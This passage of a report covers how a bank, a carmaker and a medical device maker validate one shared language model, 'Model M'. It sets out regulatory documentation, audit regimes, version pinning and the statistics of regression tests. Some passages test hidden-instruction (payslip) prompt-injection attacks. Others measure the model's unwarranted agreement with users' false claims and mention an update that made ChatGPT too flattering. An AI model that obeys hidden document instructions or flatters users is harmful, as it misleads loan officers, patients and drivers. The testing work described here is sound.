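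Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must be the ones the lender acted on, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The model's developer cannot supply these reasons because it has never seen the applicant, the bank's lending policy or the officer's decision.

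Model M can write a convincing reason for almost any refusal, so the bank needs to test whether the stated reason affected the recommendation. Suppose a draft recommends refusal because the applicant has been in the job for only eight months. A validator changes the eight months to six years and runs the file again 20 times. If the assistant still recommends refusal 19 times, something else probably drove the result. There may be several reasons, each sufficient alone, so the validator should also change them together. If the officer refused for a different reason from the one in the draft, the letter has to give the officer's reason.

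Tests for unlawful discrimination also depend on the bank's own applicants. The bank could copy 2,000 real applications and change only the name, so that the names in each pair suggest two different ethnic backgrounds. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some pairs will get different recommendations by chance, but these differences should favour each background about equally. If 60 pairs differed and 45 of them favoured the same background, the bank would have strong evidence that the names affect the recommendation, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 5,000 such tests.

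Changing names cannot reveal every problem, because a postcode or a gap in employment can stand in for ethnicity or sex. The bank should also compare outcomes. If it approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the second group's approval rate is three quarters of the first's. Differences in income or debt may explain this, so the bank should then compare applicants with similar finances. Outside home lending, US lenders generally may not ask about race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the comparison less precise.

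The bank should run the outcome comparison on the officers' final decisions as well as the drafts. Even if the drafts treat both groups alike, officers might overrule refusals more often for one of them. Since 2025, US federal agencies have been scaling back action against unintentional disparities, but some states still act against them. Treating applicants differently because of their race or sex remains illegal.

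### A validation file for the credit assistant

The table is for a bank that applies SR 26-2 voluntarily and has a loan officer decide every application. The labels in the last column mean the same as in the medical and automotive filings.

| Entry | What the bank keeps on file | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and importance | Drafts for officers to decide on, about 20,000 a year, with direct effects on consumers | New |
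| Identity of Model M | Version 1 and its configuration | Reused |
| Known faults of Model M | The developer's list, including dropped negations and unwarranted agreement | Reused |
| Design and training data | The developer's description, with a note of what it withheld | Reused |
| The bank's changes | Standing instructions and filters, with the reason for each | New |
| Negation test | 35 failures in 5,000 sentences, if a rerun of 300 shows no large change | Reused |
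| Unwarranted agreement | 42 failures in 3,000 conversations, once the bank has deleted its "support the officer" instruction and if officers do not repeat their claims | Reused |
| Unclear requests | A refusal or question in 980 of 1,000 cases | Reused |
| Everyday loan questions | The developer's 45 loan prompts, plus many more from the bank | Retested |
| Hidden text in documents | The payslip attack against the bank's filter, with repeated submissions | Retested |
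| Accuracy of drafts | Comparison with the documents in 2,000 closed files | New |
| Officers' review | The share of 100 planted errors that officers correct | New |
| Reasons for refusal | Reruns of files with the stated reason changed | New |
| Discrimination | Matched applications, and approval rates for drafts and final decisions | New |
| Independent challenge | Written objections from people able to stop the launch, and the bank's answers | New |
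| Supplier risk | Contract terms, notice of faults and a plan for outages | New |
| Monitoring | Monthly checks of drafts, officers' corrections and complaints | New |

The bank leaves out the medical-exam score. Like the device manufacturer, it should set its pass marks before anyone runs the tests, since no regulator will supply them.

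## Giving several regulators access to one evidence file

The device manufacturer, the carmaker and the bank each keep a record of Model M's identity, its known faults and how the developer trained it. Each company gets this information under its own contract, and each authority sees only what the company it regulates passes on. If the developer tells the bank about a new fault but forgets to tell the carmaker, no authority can notice the omission.

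Several authorities or customers can rely on one supplier's evidence in four main ways. The law can make the supplier hand over documents, a regulator can approve a component for reuse, an authority can recognise another body's certificate or audit, or one assessor can write a report for many customers. All four raise problems with suppliers' trade secrets, legal limits on what regulators may share, readers who lack the expertise to judge the evidence, and assessors paid by the company they assess.

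### Documents that EU law makes developers provide

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the provider of a general-purpose model (here, Model M's developer) and the provider of an AI system (usually the product maker). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 53 requires the developer to keep two sets of documents. The first is available on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the first set, and Annex XII those of the second. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025.

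The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. It includes a documentation form that specifies who may receive each item.

| Item | Product makers | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Yes | No | No |
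| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) | A range | A range | At least two significant figures |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer selected the data and checked it for bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the training data | No | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Stages of training and what the developer optimised for | No | Yes | Yes |
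| Computation used for training | No | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Evaluation results | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |

Two of the gaps matter for the invented products. The carmaker needs to know which behaviour the developer rewarded, but that part of the form goes only to authorities. None of the three product makers would learn from the form that Model M dropped 35 negations in 5,000 sentences. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the information for authorities, though Annex XI details them only for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Annex XII doesn't mention them.

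*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares these documents to model cards, which report benchmark results and known ways of failing. It concludes that the Act ensures product makers get what they need to manage their own risks, which is too optimistic if a developer provides only the minimum.

Product makers have a stronger claim under the general wording of Article 53. The documents must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers that sign the Code also promise to answer requests for further information needed for these purposes, normally within 14 days, subject to protection for trade secrets. The device manufacturer could use this promise to ask for the negation results. The developer would have trouble defending the failure rate as a trade secret, because any customer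 with enough test sentences could measure it. The developer could reasonably keep its own test sentences private, though.

Under the Code, a national authority that wants a developer's documents asks the AI Office, which then requests them from the developer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Developers keep earlier versions of the documents until ten years after the model's release, so investigators of a later accident could see what the developer wrote about version 1.

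### Agreements along the supply chain

Article 25 of the Act gives some product makers a right to more than the minimum documents. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened it in two places.

The first applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The bank would do this if it used the developer's ordinary chat assistant to assess borrowers. The developer would then have to provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one.

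The second applies when a company builds a high-risk system from a supplier's model, as the device manufacturer and the bank do with Model M. The company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers using free and open-source licences are generally exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Act gives no further detail on the agreement's contents, apart from a reference to the state of the art. A small device manufacturer may therefore have to accept the developer's standard terms, although the AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

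Since the amendments, breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither rule applies yet, because Article 25 takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for lending and August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, product makers depend on Article 53 and their own contracts.

Receiving the developer's documents does not relieve a product maker of responsibility. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a developer generally can't be liable for risks that arise solely from a customer's use of the model unless, for example, the developer failed to warn of a known limitation. They propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the customer test its adapted version in context. If the developer keeps the base version, people can later rerun a harmful case on both versions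 to find out whether the fault began in the base model or the adaptation.

Comparing the base model with the bank's version would be useful if Model M started dropping negations only after the bank added its own instructions. The comparison is less reliable for unwarranted agreement, because the bank's instruction to "support the officer's judgement" might bring out a tendency created by the developer's training. The base model would then pass and the bank's version would fail, so the bank would appear solely at fault.

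The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and components, so an injured patient may be able to claim against both companies. A borrower who is refused a loan probably couldn't claim under it, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

### Medical devices, vehicles and credit under the amended Act

Medical device law is in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so from 2 August 2028 the triage assistant will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as device law. One notified body, an organisation that member states authorise to assess products, will check both in a single procedure. To reduce duplication further, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives at least equal protection, and manufacturers may then be able to skip the matching parts of the Act.

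Vehicle law is in Section B, where almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists vehicles alongside medical devices under the August 2028 date, but that date matters much less to carmakers because EU vehicle rules are supposed to incorporate similar requirements "in due course", and the amended Act sets no deadline. The in-car assistant would probably count as a safety component because its failure could endanger people, whereas software that only picks music would not. Member states may allow road tests to check whether such systems would meet the Act's requirements.

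The carmaker therefore can't use Article 25 to obtain evidence about Model M. It can still ask for the Annex XII documents, because the developer must provide them as the supplier of a general-purpose model, whatever the customer's industry.

Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the rules for it apply from 2 December 2027. A bank that builds the credit assistant under its own name is both its provider and its user. The bank checks its own compliance without a notified body, assesses the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the assistant, and sends the results to its financial supervisor. If the assistant is already in use by December 2027, most of these duties will apply only after a significant change to its design.

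The notified body will therefore examine the triage assistant before sale. The bank's supervisor may never ask for the evidence on Model M, and the vehicle authority will work under different legislation. The Act gives all three product makers some access to one developer's documents but doesn't provide for a single review of those documents.

### Reusable software in aircraft

Aircraft makers often use the same operating system or communications software in several aircraft. In 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued Advisory Circular 20-148, which describes how a supplier can get such software accepted once and reuse that acceptance in later projects. The FAA assesses the software during its first aircraft or equipment project, then gives the supplier an acceptance letter.

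The supplier states whether its evidence meets each objective of the aviation software standard fully, partly or not at all. It gives the FAA its plans, configuration records and a summary of the results. For the companies that will integrate the component, it writes a data sheet listing the component's functions, limitations, assumptions and open faults, and any behaviour that could affect the rest of the aircraft, such as slow responses.

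The integrator must show that it is using the accepted version unchanged, that the supplier's assumptions hold in its own system, and that none of the open faults is dangerous there. It also completes the objectives the supplier only partly met, usually by testing on the actual hardware. The company seeking approval remains responsible for the whole aircraft, including the reused component.

Crediting each objective separately would suit Model M's evidence file. A regulator could give the developer full credit for identifying version 1, partial credit for the negation test and none for response times in a tunnel. The carmaker would then know what it still had to test. Carmakers already check suppliers' assumptions about safety elements out of context, but a letter from one regulator would mean the developer didn't have to defend the same result to every customer's regulator.

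The rest of the method is much harder to apply. Aviation engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe a "semantic gap" in AI systems, which lack a specification of the exact output for each input. Engineers can't point to the part of Model M that implements the requirement "keep the negation". They can set a limit on the failure rate and test against it, which is a different kind of proof.

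The FAA also regulates every aircraft that uses the component. No single US agency regulates all three of the triage, in-car and credit assistants, so three agencies would first have to agree on the objectives.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor states its security claims, often following a profile that experts have agreed for that type of product. A licensed laboratory tests the claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Around 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, mainly for products that follow internationally agreed profiles. For other products, they recognise certificates only at the lower levels of assurance. The vendor remains responsible for the product, and each certificate covers a named version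 in a stated configuration.

Smart cards are the closest precedent for Model M. One company may make the chip and another the software. After evaluating the chip, a laboratory writes a shorter confidential report for whichever laboratory will evaluate the finished card. The second laboratory relies on this report instead of repeating the work on the chip. It checks that the software follows the chip maker's security guidance, then tests the complete card by attacking it. The chip report usually has to be less than 18 months old, because attackers keep finding new methods.

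Model M's assessor could write such a report for the notified body that examines the triage assistant. The assessor could report, for example, that a hidden instruction succeeds in 7% of attempts without a filter, and describe the attacks so that the notified body could try them on the finished product. This would be far more useful to the notified body than a public certificate that gives only a pass or fail.

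The main difficulty is agreeing on the profile. Security experts can agree that a card must not reveal its secret key, and a laboratory can then look for ways to extract the key. For Model M, experts from three sectors would have to agree on claims that matter to all of them. The claim "follows no instructions hidden in documents" might be suitable, but "gives safe answers" would not be, because the sectors differ on what counts as safe.

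### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one organisation audits a device manufacturer's quality management for the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Quality management includes how the company controls design changes, handles complaints and corrects faults. The auditor uses an international standard plus each country's extra requirements, and audits the manufacturer every year in a three-year cycle.

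The regulators authorise and monitor the auditing organisations and receive their reports, and each regulator decides how to act on them. Canada requires the audit for most devices above its lowest risk class. The FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still inspect for a particular reason. Passing the audit does not mean a device is approved, and the manufacturer remains responsible for its products.

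A similar audit of Model M's developer could check whether the company records faults, tests each new version and warns every customer on the same day. This would address the case of the forgotten carmaker. The audit would also remain useful after a model update because it examines how the company works. But an auditor could find the company's procedures for recording dropped negations excellent without judging whether a rate of 0.7% is too high.

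The medical programme's five regulators also have the advantage of overseeing the same kind of product and already accepting much the same standard. In an AI version, the FDA, NHTSA and the Federal Reserve would first have to agree on shared requirements. They could start with a few, such as keeping versions identifiable, reporting faults and preserving test records.

### Service-organisation reports

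Thousands of companies may use the same payroll or payment processor, and their auditors can't all inspect it. The processor therefore hires an accounting firm to examine its controls and gives the report to customers in confidence. In the United States, such reports are called SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 2 reports cover security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly.

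For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months, and describes each test and any exceptions. For example, if the processor promises to remove departing employees' access within a day, the auditor might check 25 departures and report that two people kept their access for a week.

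The report also lists controls that the customer must operate itself, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. For example, a payment processor may assume that the customer reviews its list of authorised users every month, and a customer that doesn't do this can't fully rely on the report. The conditions of use in Model M's safety case have the same function. US guidance on suppliers allows banks to use such reports, but the banks remain responsible for the outcome.

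The bank could learn from an ordinary SOC 2 report on Model M's developer whether the company protects customers' data and controls changes to its systems. The report probably wouldn't include the rate of dropped negations. The developer could instead hire the accounting firm for "agreed-upon procedures", in which the firm carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The firm could rerun the 5,000 sentences on version 1, count the failures and confirm that the developer left nothing out. All three product makers could read the findings and show them to their authorities if the contract allowed it.

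### Trade secrets and the legal power to share

Trade secrets are the easier of these obstacles to overcome, because every channel already separates what authorities and assessors see from what customers see. As with a device master file, Model M's developer could explain a fault only to regulators but should tell every customer that the fault exists.

Regulators' powers are harder to change. US law generally prevents the FDA from sharing a company's trade secrets with agencies outside its own department without the company's permission, so the FDA couldn't simply send a device master file on Model M to NHTSA or the Federal Reserve. Bank examiners' findings are also confidential, and a bank normally can't show them to a carmaker that uses the same model.

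The AI Act provides for some sharing between regulators. Authorities that supervise banks under the Act should report relevant findings to the European Central Bank, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authority in charge of the product. But the EU also restricts the reuse of information. Information the AI Office collects while supervising AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act, and enforcers of the Act and of the EU's law on online platforms may exchange information only if the company agrees. A vehicle authority acting under vehicle law has no obvious way to request Model M's documents through the AI Office.

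The developer can avoid most of this by sending the same file to every authority itself, or by consenting in writing to the exchange. The developer should include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The three authorities can then confirm that they have the same file by calculating the code from their own copies and comparing the results.

### Expertise and the assessor's fee

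Sharing the file only helps readers who can assess it. Medical notified bodies know a great deal about devices but may never have examined a language model. Locherer and colleagues cite concern about a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components, and point to a lack of concrete assessment methods that notified bodies accept. Since July, the Act has had a separate category for systems based on general-purpose models or generative AI, so a notified body can't rely only on its experience with older kinds of software.

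Common Criteria handles this problem best, because specialist laboratories do the testing and other countries rely on their results. Accounting firms and quality auditors understand procedures well but usually lack this technical knowledge. The AI Act lets national authorities call on a scientific panel of experts, possibly for a fee. The panel might help a small country's regulator read Model M's training documentation.

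In most of these systems, the company being assessed pays the assessor, and independence rules reduce the resulting conflict of interest. Under the Act, notified bodies may not work as consultants on high-risk systems. Under Common Criteria, a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Aviation has a related problem because the FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. Congress tightened the rules for this delegation in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

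Selective reporting can distort the evidence even when every assessor is honest. Suppose Model M's true rate of dropped negations is 1%, and the developer hires five assessors who each test 1,000 different sentences. By chance, the lowest of their five results will average about 0.65%. If the developer shares only that report, everything in it will be true, but readers will think the error rate is about a third lower than it is. Customers should insist that the developer register each assessment before it starts and disclose all the results.

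The European Union's amendments include a better arrangement for some systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the task if the body performs badly, while the company pays the fee. None of the three invented products falls under this rule, but their authorities could copy it and jointly choose the assessor for Model M. The outside assessors now working inside AI developers still depend on agreements with those developers.

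### Which channels need a fixed component

An AC 20-148 approval or a Common Criteria certificate applies to one identified version of a component, and the supplier has to analyse any change before anyone can rely on the old evidence. Both also need a stable specification that an assessor can check the component against. Model M's developer could freeze version 1, at least for a few years, but it couldn't write a complete specification for a model that people can ask almost anything. Either precedent could therefore work only for narrow claims about a frozen version, such as resistance to hidden instructions.

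The single audit programme and SOC reports require stable procedures, but the product can change. The AI Act also allows for change by requiring the developer to keep its documentation up to date. All three would still work for a new version of Model M, but they provide little direct evidence of how it behaves.

| Channel | Who sees what | Who stays responsible | Main obstacle | Fixed component and stable specification? | What it would take for Model M |
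|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documents | Authorities can request more than product makers receive | Developer for the model, product maker for the product | No required evaluation results for product makers | No | Contracts that add test results and known faults |
| AC 20-148 | The FAA sees detailed evidence; integrators get a data sheet | Company seeking approval for the aircraft | No agency covers all three sectors | Both | A frozen version and agreed objectives |
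| Common Criteria | The laboratory sees the details; the public sees the certificate | Vendor | Agreeing on claims that suit all three sectors | Both | A narrow profile and confidential reports for product assessors |
| Single audit programme | All five regulators receive the audit report | Manufacturer | Auditors examine procedures, not the model's answers | No, but stable procedures | A common list of requirements for developers |
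| SOC reports | Customers and their auditors read the report in confidence | Each customer for its own use | The developer chooses and pays the assessor | No, but stable controls | Specified tests and disclosure of every assessment |

Model M's developer could start without new legislation by sending all three authorities the same file and permitting them to discuss it with each other. It could also have an assessor they all accept rerun the negation and hidden-instruction tests. The authorities would then be judging the same result, though they might still disagree about whether 0.7% is acceptable.

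## Keeping the evidence valid when the model changes

The file the developer sent to all three authorities describes version 1 of Model M. Suppose the developer releases version 2 and announces that it will retire version 1 in six months. In the developer's tests, version 2 drops the "not" in 20 of the 5,000 sentences, down from 35. But it agrees with the user's false statement in 84 of the 3,000 conversations, up from 42. The carmaker also finds that version 2 reasons for longer, so its average response takes 2.8 seconds instead of 1.5.

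The developer can fairly advertise better handling of negation, but 84 in 3,000 is 2.8%, which is above the 2% maximum claimed in the shared part of the safety case. The bank relies on that maximum, and the carmaker relies on getting an answer within two seconds.

### What each change invalidates

Product makers change their products too, and some of these changes undermine the developer's evidence as well as their own.

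| Change | Who makes it | Evidence that no longer holds | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions | Product maker | Tests of the finished product, and shared claims whose conditions the new wording breaks | The developer's other results, after a small rerun |
| New tool or document library | Product maker | Tests of hidden instructions and of accuracy with the new material | The developer's other results, after a small rerun |
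| Fine-tuning | Product maker | Every measured failure rate, including the developer's | The record of how the developer trained the original model |
| New filter or other software around the same model | Developer | Refusals, attacks and response times | Most other results, after a small rerun |
| New weights (the values a model learns in training) | Developer | Every measured failure rate | Test questions, methods and the list of hazards |
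| Requests sent to a different model | Developer or cloud platform | Every measured failure rate, and the model's identity | Test questions, methods and the list of hazards |

The last row is the most dangerous if the product maker misses the announcement, because its own records will show no change at all.

### What version pinning covers

With version pinning, a product requests a named version of the model, and the developer promises not to change that version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each Claude model name refers to fixed weights and a fixed configuration, and that an updated model gets a new name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

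A difference that is minor for a chat service may matter in medicine. If a new filter blocked one more message in a thousand, the triage assistant would fail to answer about 1,000 more of its million conversations a year.

Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. Google Cloud offers aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable model, and Anthropic has similar aliases for some older models. A product maker should therefore record the exact version behind the name it tested.

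Test settings can disappear as well. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. A product maker that tested at a low temperature could not repeat the test through that version.

### Retirement dates and the life of a product

Developers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and their published terms differ widely. The table lists these terms as of early December 2026, except for Google Cloud's, which date from May. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

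| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards | Example of a model's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models and three for specialised variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to buy continued access | GPT-5: 16 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months |
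| Google's Gemini API | Varies; two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Recently, they have gone to another model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: eight weeks |
| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | They usually fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, so a product maker may get the least warning when a model has a serious fault. OpenAI's list also shows that GPT-4.1 got only three months between notice and shutdown instead of six, and gives no reason. Customers who buy Claude through some cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, have to check the platform's own dates. A product maker should put the notice period in its contract instead of relying on a web page.

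A product maker will notice when a request fails, but may not notice when it is redirected to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A product built on the older model could have continued working while its evidence file described a model it no longer used. Releasebot reports that Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December. The replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, may reason for longer on complex tasks, and Google advises customers to review their time limits. In an in-car assistant, the extra time could make a command arrive late.

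Many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more. If each AI model lasted 16 months, a carmaker would need about eleven models over the life of one car, and it might have chosen the first years before the car went on sale. Hospital equipment often lasts around ten years. Short notice can be a problem even for software-only devices, because the FDA aims to review a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions. Sixty days' notice would therefore be too short, although Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, typically a year after release.

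The carmaker could avoid losing Model M when the developer retires it by licensing a copy that runs inside the car. The car would need enough computing power, and the carmaker would have to deal with any security flaws found after the developer stopped supporting that version. The device manufacturer could instead pay for continued access to version 1. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, which might help investigators reconstruct an old accident, but product makers can't build on a model that is only in storage.

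### The arithmetic of a regression test

A regression test checks whether an update has made something worse. The tester gives both versions the same kind of questions and compares their failure rates. To plan the test, the tester chooses the old rate *p*₁, the worse rate *p*₂ that the test should detect, and how often the test may be wrong. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to *p*₂, the number of independent trials for each version is approximately:

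*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the chance of detection. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800 trials per version. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% requires about 185,000 trials per version, roughly a hundred times as many, even though the failure rate doubles in both cases. At one minute per answer, reviewing both versions would take about 60 hours for the first comparison and more than 6,000 for the second.

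The developer's 3,000 conversations were easily enough to detect the rise in unwarranted agreement. If the two versions were equally prone to it, a gap as large as 42 versus 84 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed. Suppose version 1 fails 1% of questions, and version 2 fails 80% of those plus enough new ones to raise its failure rate to 2%. On most questions both versions pass or both fail, so the tester can compare them on the few where only one fails. About 1,000 questions, each given to both versions, would then be enough to detect the increase, instead of 1,800 for each version. The saving shrinks if the models' answers vary a lot from run to run.

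For rare, dangerous failures, testing version 2 against the original limit usually takes fewer cases than comparing it with version 1. The device manufacturer can check its limit of one missed emergency in a thousand by repeating its test of about 4,750 cases. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 18,500 cases for each version. Some of the 4,750 cases should be new each time, in case the developer has trained version 2 on the old ones.

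A regression test can also pass by luck. A test with an 80% chance of detection misses one in five rises of the size it was designed to detect. Tests can also raise false alarms. If the developer runs 20 separate tests on an update that changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The developer should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and should repeat any test that gives a surprising result, using new questions.

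### Scheduled re-testing and rollback

Regression tests before an update don't help with unannounced changes. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether a manufacturer could rerun a performance test every night to catch a cloud supplier changing its model unexpectedly. This would work well for sudden, large changes, but a single night's run of 300 negation sentences provides too little data to detect small ones. Over 30 nights the manufacturer would have 9,000 results, though repeating the same 300 sentences gives less information than using new ones.

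A nightly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore it. The product maker could set a stricter threshold and also track response times, answer lengths and refusals. All three can shift noticeably when the surrounding software changes, and a computer can measure them without a reviewer.

A product maker can roll back a bad update to the previous version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But a customer can roll back only while the developer still offers the old version. Model M's customers therefore have six months to find the faults in version 2, minus any time they spend deciding whether to switch. A bank or manufacturer that fine-tuned its own copy may also be unable to roll back, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with the base model.

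### Planned changes to medical devices

A US device manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that interprets patients' symptoms would be hard to describe as anything else. The main way to avoid repeated submissions is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA reviews future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version retains:

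1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance;
3. an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This suits a device manufacturer that intends to retrain its own algorithm on more scans. The recommendation is harder to follow for the triage assistant because version 2 of the model did not exist when the manufacturer wrote its plan. The plan could allow any successor to version 1 that accepts the same inputs and passes the emergency, over-referral and reassurance tests. Such a plan would specify the tests precisely but give little detail about what had changed inside the model, and the FDA has not settled whether this is specific enough.

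The plan must also state whether the manufacturer will make each change manually or automatically. The agency will consider automatic changes and suggests setting boundaries for them. A supplier that replaced Model M without notice would be making an automatic change without such boundaries.

If version 2 fails one of the preset tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and would probably need a new submission. If the manufacturer releases it anyway, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

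Law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers to start on the plan during product design, on the grounds that the plan has to be part of the initial marketing authorisation. A manufacturer can also add a plan later, but only through another marketing submission, so the advice is still sound.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI covers changes that suppliers make to their models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change: the manufacturer's own updates, a model that continues to evolve, and updates by an outside developer. The FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change. It also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate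 an outside developer's changes, and Covington reports that the paper mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes now, which is sensible whatever the FDA decides.

Performance can also decline when nobody changes the device. Lenz points out that the quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again after a design change, but a generative AI device may drift without one. A new illness, for example, might lead patients to describe symptoms that the original tests never included. The discussion paper suggests repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. The manufacturer should do all three for the triage assistant, because the symptoms patients describe can change even if the model version stays fixed.

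### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to have a system for managing software updates. An authority certifies this system for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker has to identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that it works with their other systems, and decide whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker may need to extend the approval before releasing the update. Identification numbers link the approved systems to their software versions. For over-the-air updates, the carmaker must also inform the driver and ensure that a failed installation restores the old software or leaves the car in a safe state.

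These rules work well if Model M runs inside the car. The carmaker would package version 2 as an update, find that it is too slow for the approved assistant, and keep version 1. If Model M runs on the developer's servers, a change there could alter how every car responds even though nothing new is installed in the cars. The regulation was written mainly for software packages that go into vehicles, so the carmaker should treat a change on the server as an update even if the wording doesn't clearly require it. The carmaker should also have the car reject commands from any model version that the carmaker has not approved.

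The speech recogniser needs the same treatment because it can change independently of Model M. The Talk2Drive experiment used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe spoken commands, and OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper in February 2027. A carmaker using that service would have to repeat its spoken tests even if Model M stayed the same.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises draft guidance on the in-service monitoring that the new UN rules require for self-driving cars, including reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. One proposal would treat a decline in the system's abilities as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justified this. This sensibly avoids reporting every missed turn, but an extra second of delay could affect every journey without causing an event serious enough to report. In May 2026 the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds"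 among its topics for future work. The carmaker should therefore track delay and misunderstood commands itself, including in cars where a driver remains responsible.

The United States does not apply Regulation No. 156, but a carmaker that also sells there could reasonably use the same update procedure.

### Continuing monitoring in a bank

The bank needs no outside approval to move the credit assistant to version 2, so it can switch within weeks. But nobody outside the bank would stop a careless switch. Under the US model-risk guidance that it applies voluntarily, the bank would validate the changed model and then keep monitoring it.

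The validators can rerun the 2,000 closed loan files, the matched applications and the tests of stated reasons on version 2. They also have to address its tendency to agree with officers. If officers make a false statement in 300 files a month and the model repeats 2.8% of them, about eight drafts a month will contain the mistake. If the bank now keeps officers' opinions out of the model's input, the validators should test whether that solves the problem.

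Monthly monitoring would be slow to detect a rise in false statements. Version 1 made a false statement in 1.5% of drafts for the closed files. To detect a rise to 3%, with the same statistical error rates as before, the bank would have to review about 1,000 new drafts. At 100 a month, that would take ten months, and version 2 may be close to retirement by then. A larger review in the first month would be much more useful.

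The bank might also misread its officers' corrections. If officers correct fewer drafts after the update, version 2 may be more accurate, or it may be repeating what the officers already believe. The validators can plant another 100 errors to find out whether the officers are still checking.

### Three products on three versions

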